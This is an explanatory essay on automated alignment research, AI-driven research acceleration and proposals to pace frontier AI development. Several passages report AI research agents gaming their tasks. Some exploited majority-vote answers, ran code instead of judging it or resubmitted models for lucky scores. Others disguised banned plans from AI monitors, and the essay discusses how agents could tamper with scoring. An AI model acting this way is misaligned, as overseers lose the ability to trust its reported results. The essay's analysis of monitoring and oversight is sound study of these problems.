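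The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to have its model judge whether code was correct, but ran the code instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which would otherwise have scored highly without revealing anything about supervision.

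In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved on to ten common faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that bypass a model's refusals. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and building on one another's results. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

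The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting a faulty measure of success) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, they also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to come up with a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and a researcher allowed that many would also have done better.

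The two studies had different results on how much guidance agents need. In the April study, agents did much better when each had a different starting point, and without one they soon converged on similar ideas. In the August study, starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference. The August agents were newer models and began with a shared survey of published methods, which may have given them the guidance the April agents lacked.

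In the August test closest to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly more capable model, the reverse of the usual order. That model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. However, Claude Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covered only the ten faults, while Anthropic's full training also has to deal with others.

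### When compute replaces people as the limit

At $22 an hour, an agent that works around the clock costs about $193,000 a year. One percent of Anthropic's computing bill is roughly $180 million a year, which would pay for more than 900 such agents. This estimate is rough, because experiments on large models cost far more than those in the April study. Still, a company with 900 agents would have enough junior researchers, but would be short of compute for their experiments and of people to choose the problems and check the answers.

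Human checking limits how much AI can speed up research. If people must do a share *h* of the work, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which can't exceed 1/*h* however fast the AI is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that stays human | AI does the rest twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
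|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |

If humans still do 30% of the work, research can become at most about 3.3 times as fast, even if everything else is instant. Hiring more people to check results raises this limit, but the field is short of experienced people.

The human share can also grow if agents produce more than a person would have. The August agents proposed 1,601 methods. At one hour each, one person would need 40 working weeks to check them. A study covered by Ars Technica and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary programming. AI agents produced more code, but teams did not finish more software because human review absorbed the gain.

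Chen and colleagues made checking easier by having each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing the result, and by using other AI systems as monitors. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some had tried to disguise a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. The 2.4% is a minimum, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research and confirmed the cheating, and it may have missed tricks that it tends to use. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that was trying hard could tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

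### Whether safety is harder to automate

Both experiments used problems that a computer can score. Anthropic concedes that it chose the April problem for this reason and that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. A capabilities team can check whether a new model solves more programming tasks, but a safety team has to judge how a model will behave in untested situations where it may have a reason to hide its aims.

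An agent working on such a problem could produce a convincing but wrong answer that the people checking it might not notice. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and others, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, on this danger. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take days too, and an automated researcher could no longer try hundreds of ideas in a weekend. They therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Rare or unknown faults are even harder to work on, because automated researchers have no test to measure their progress against.

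Capabilities research has fuzzy problems too. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a sceptical Chinese article on AI that improves itself, points out that new designs for AI systems and scientific breakthroughs don't come with a ready-made test. Safety and capabilities research therefore differ in degree, but even a modest difference could matter a lot. If humans still had to do 30% of safety research and 10% of capabilities research, and AI did the rest ten times as fast, safety research would speed up 2.7-fold and capabilities research 5.3-fold.

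Wen and colleagues hope to narrow the difference with the method they were studying. If a weak supervisor could reliably train a stronger model, people could train AI systems to judge fuzzy research. The plan is reasonable but partly circular, because someone has to establish that the AI judge is trustworthy before using it to decide which safety methods work. For now, people can make the most progress by building better tests, which Wen and colleagues also identify as the new bottleneck. Once a good test exists, agents can do much of the remaining work cheaply.

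Company managers would decide how many agents work on safety. A donor can pay for agents that run on a commercial model, as Coefficient Giving is doing through Resolution, but companies can use their newest models before anyone else. In a company run largely by agents, a manager could halve safety research by changing a compute allocation, without any researcher having to resign or lose a job. Embedded evaluators could expose such a cut by reporting what share of the company's research agents work on safety and whether those agents use its best model.

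### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed estimate comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

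The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and other causes, such as more compute, for the rest.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take its judgement largely on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points to another reason for outside review. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less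 than twofold. In a confidential version, it called a speedup above twofold plausible, but thought its central estimate, just under twofold, was more likely too high than too low.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's report to revise their forecasts for the AI Futures Project. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is about the result of crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

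Their forecast depends heavily on one report with most of its key evidence removed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Three months later the forecast had moved a long way, and it could move back if METR revised its estimate to 1.3. But several simpler methods in the November update also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the forecasters argue that a chance of such early dates is reason enough to prepare.

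Google DeepMind's evidence is contradictory. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report for its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It said that AI was automating parts of the work but that people were still involved. According to Huxiu, by September AI was completing 91.3% of Google's code changes, but only 11.9% of the finished packages of changes had needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

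In an interview published on November 29, the head of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to Huxiu, he attributed the strong performance of the Gemini 4 models to the role earlier models played in designing, building and testing them.

Both statements could be true. AI can contribute to every stage of a project and still not shorten it much if people remain the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. The company also had different incentives each time. Disclosing a large acceleration in a safety report could oblige it to adopt stricter safeguards, while an executive giving an interview wants to show that the company is ahead. The October report deserves more weight because it describes measurements, but repeating those measurements on Google's newest models would provide stronger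 evidence than either statement.

Other evidence is also mixed. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early results from a new Epoch AI test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up its research but still perform unevenly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Owen's conclusion is compatible with METR's estimate because AI can make researchers faster well before it can replace them.

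Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for safety research. Without one, we can't tell whether automation is helping safety research catch up. Suppose that AI would reach some dangerous level in two years at today's pace, and that safety researchers complete one unit of work a year.

| What changes | Years until the danger | Safety work a year | Safety work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
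| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both kinds of research double in speed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Capabilities double, safety rises by 30% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The same, with a one-year pause in capabilities | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

If automation speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety researchers finish no more work before AI becomes dangerous, and they finish less if capabilities research speeds up more. Automating safety research and slowing capabilities work better together than apart, because each extra year gained by a pause produces more when safety research is faster.

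### What AI company staff asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that 1,171 people have now signed. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety. They believe that automated research could make AI systems too capable for people to understand or control. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

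In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) explains that the statement's signatories wanted to make sure a slowdown would be possible later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or specify what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last, who should decide, or what companies should do with the time. This probably helped them attract signatures, and it allowed both Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse the statement without changing their plans.

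The signatories argue that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as the race models would predict. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But OpenAI twice halted some of its training in 2026 without any agreement, so companies can pause for a few weeks on their own. They say they can't risk a pause long enough for a rival to overtake them.

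John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Whether they do so is a reasonable test of the executives who signed, since they don't need the government's permission to work out how they would verify one another's pauses. They might need legal advice, though, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

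### What has happened since

Company leaders went further in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. Elon Musk called him "right", and Sam Altman also spoke in favour of slowing down, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the first of the essay's three steps, permanent access for outside evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did.

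Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry accused the companies of fearmongering, after Amodei wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

The governments have since agreed to talk, but not to slow down. Axios reported that after a summit in September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said after the two presidents met again in November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The companies have let in outside evaluators but have not announced a joint slowdown.

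Pressure for a pause grew after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers his talks.

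Amodei made a more specific proposal in a second essay on November 30. According to Huxiu, he urged Congress to bar companies from using a breakthrough model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days after training it. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the essay as a five-part plan for legislation, along with steps that Anthropic had taken alone. Altman called for a gradually rising limit on the intelligence of AI systems.

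If a company produced such a model every six months, a 90-day freeze would limit its capabilities teams to the previous model about half the time. The benefit to safety would depend on whether the law let safety teams use the new model during the freeze. If it did, they would have better research assistants than the capabilities teams for up to three months at a time. If nobody could use the model, safety teams would get the extra time but not the better assistants.

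### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

The most common objection to slowing capabilities is that China would catch up. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would last 16 months, in which American companies would make eight months' progress. They would gain eight extra months for safety work but lose their whole lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next models are and on what China does with equal capability. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

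Lifland and colleagues reply that racing may not preserve the lead. They think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, when a company rushes to build such a model before it can protect it, its rivals may get it too. This is a reason to improve security first, but it supports a long pause only if that would take a long time.

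A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A new company might struggle to afford legally required audits and licences, while OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for them easily. A limit on only the most capable models would have the opposite effect, because followers could keep improving until they reached it. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of leading companies that support expensive licences but oppose limits on their own largest training runs.

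Verification would be difficult, though limits on large training runs would be much easier to check than limits on automated research. Training a large model takes months and up to gigawatts of electricity, as Huxiu points out, so an inspector could look for data centres and power use. But automated research can advance through small experiments. The August agents needed one chip for half an hour to test an idea, and a company could hide thousands of similar capabilities experiments among its ordinary work. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for control over the pace of automated AI development, which is one of the hardest things to observe.

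Embedded evaluators could see more, but they would need the right to report a violation. METR's report on Anthropic is a useful precedent for access but a discouraging one for publication. An inspector who had to leave out most of the evidence would have trouble convincing a rival company, let alone the Chinese government, that Anthropic had slowed down. Inspectors could instead show the full evidence to a small group that both sides trust and publish only whether the company had complied.

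Companies might also spend the extra time on something other than safety. In the earlier example, a company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Halving its capabilities research would free 25% of its compute. If a fifth of that went to safety, safety's share would double to 10%. If all the freed compute went to customers, safety teams would get more time but no more compute, and the company would earn more money to spend on faster development after the slowdown.

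More time also helps less with faults that appear only in more capable models, since researchers can't study them until such models exist. But researchers still have plenty of problems to work on in today's models, including cheating by agents and weak monitoring. A slowdown agreement could require companies to move a fixed share of the freed compute to safety research. That rule would be easier to negotiate in advance than after product teams had claimed the chips.
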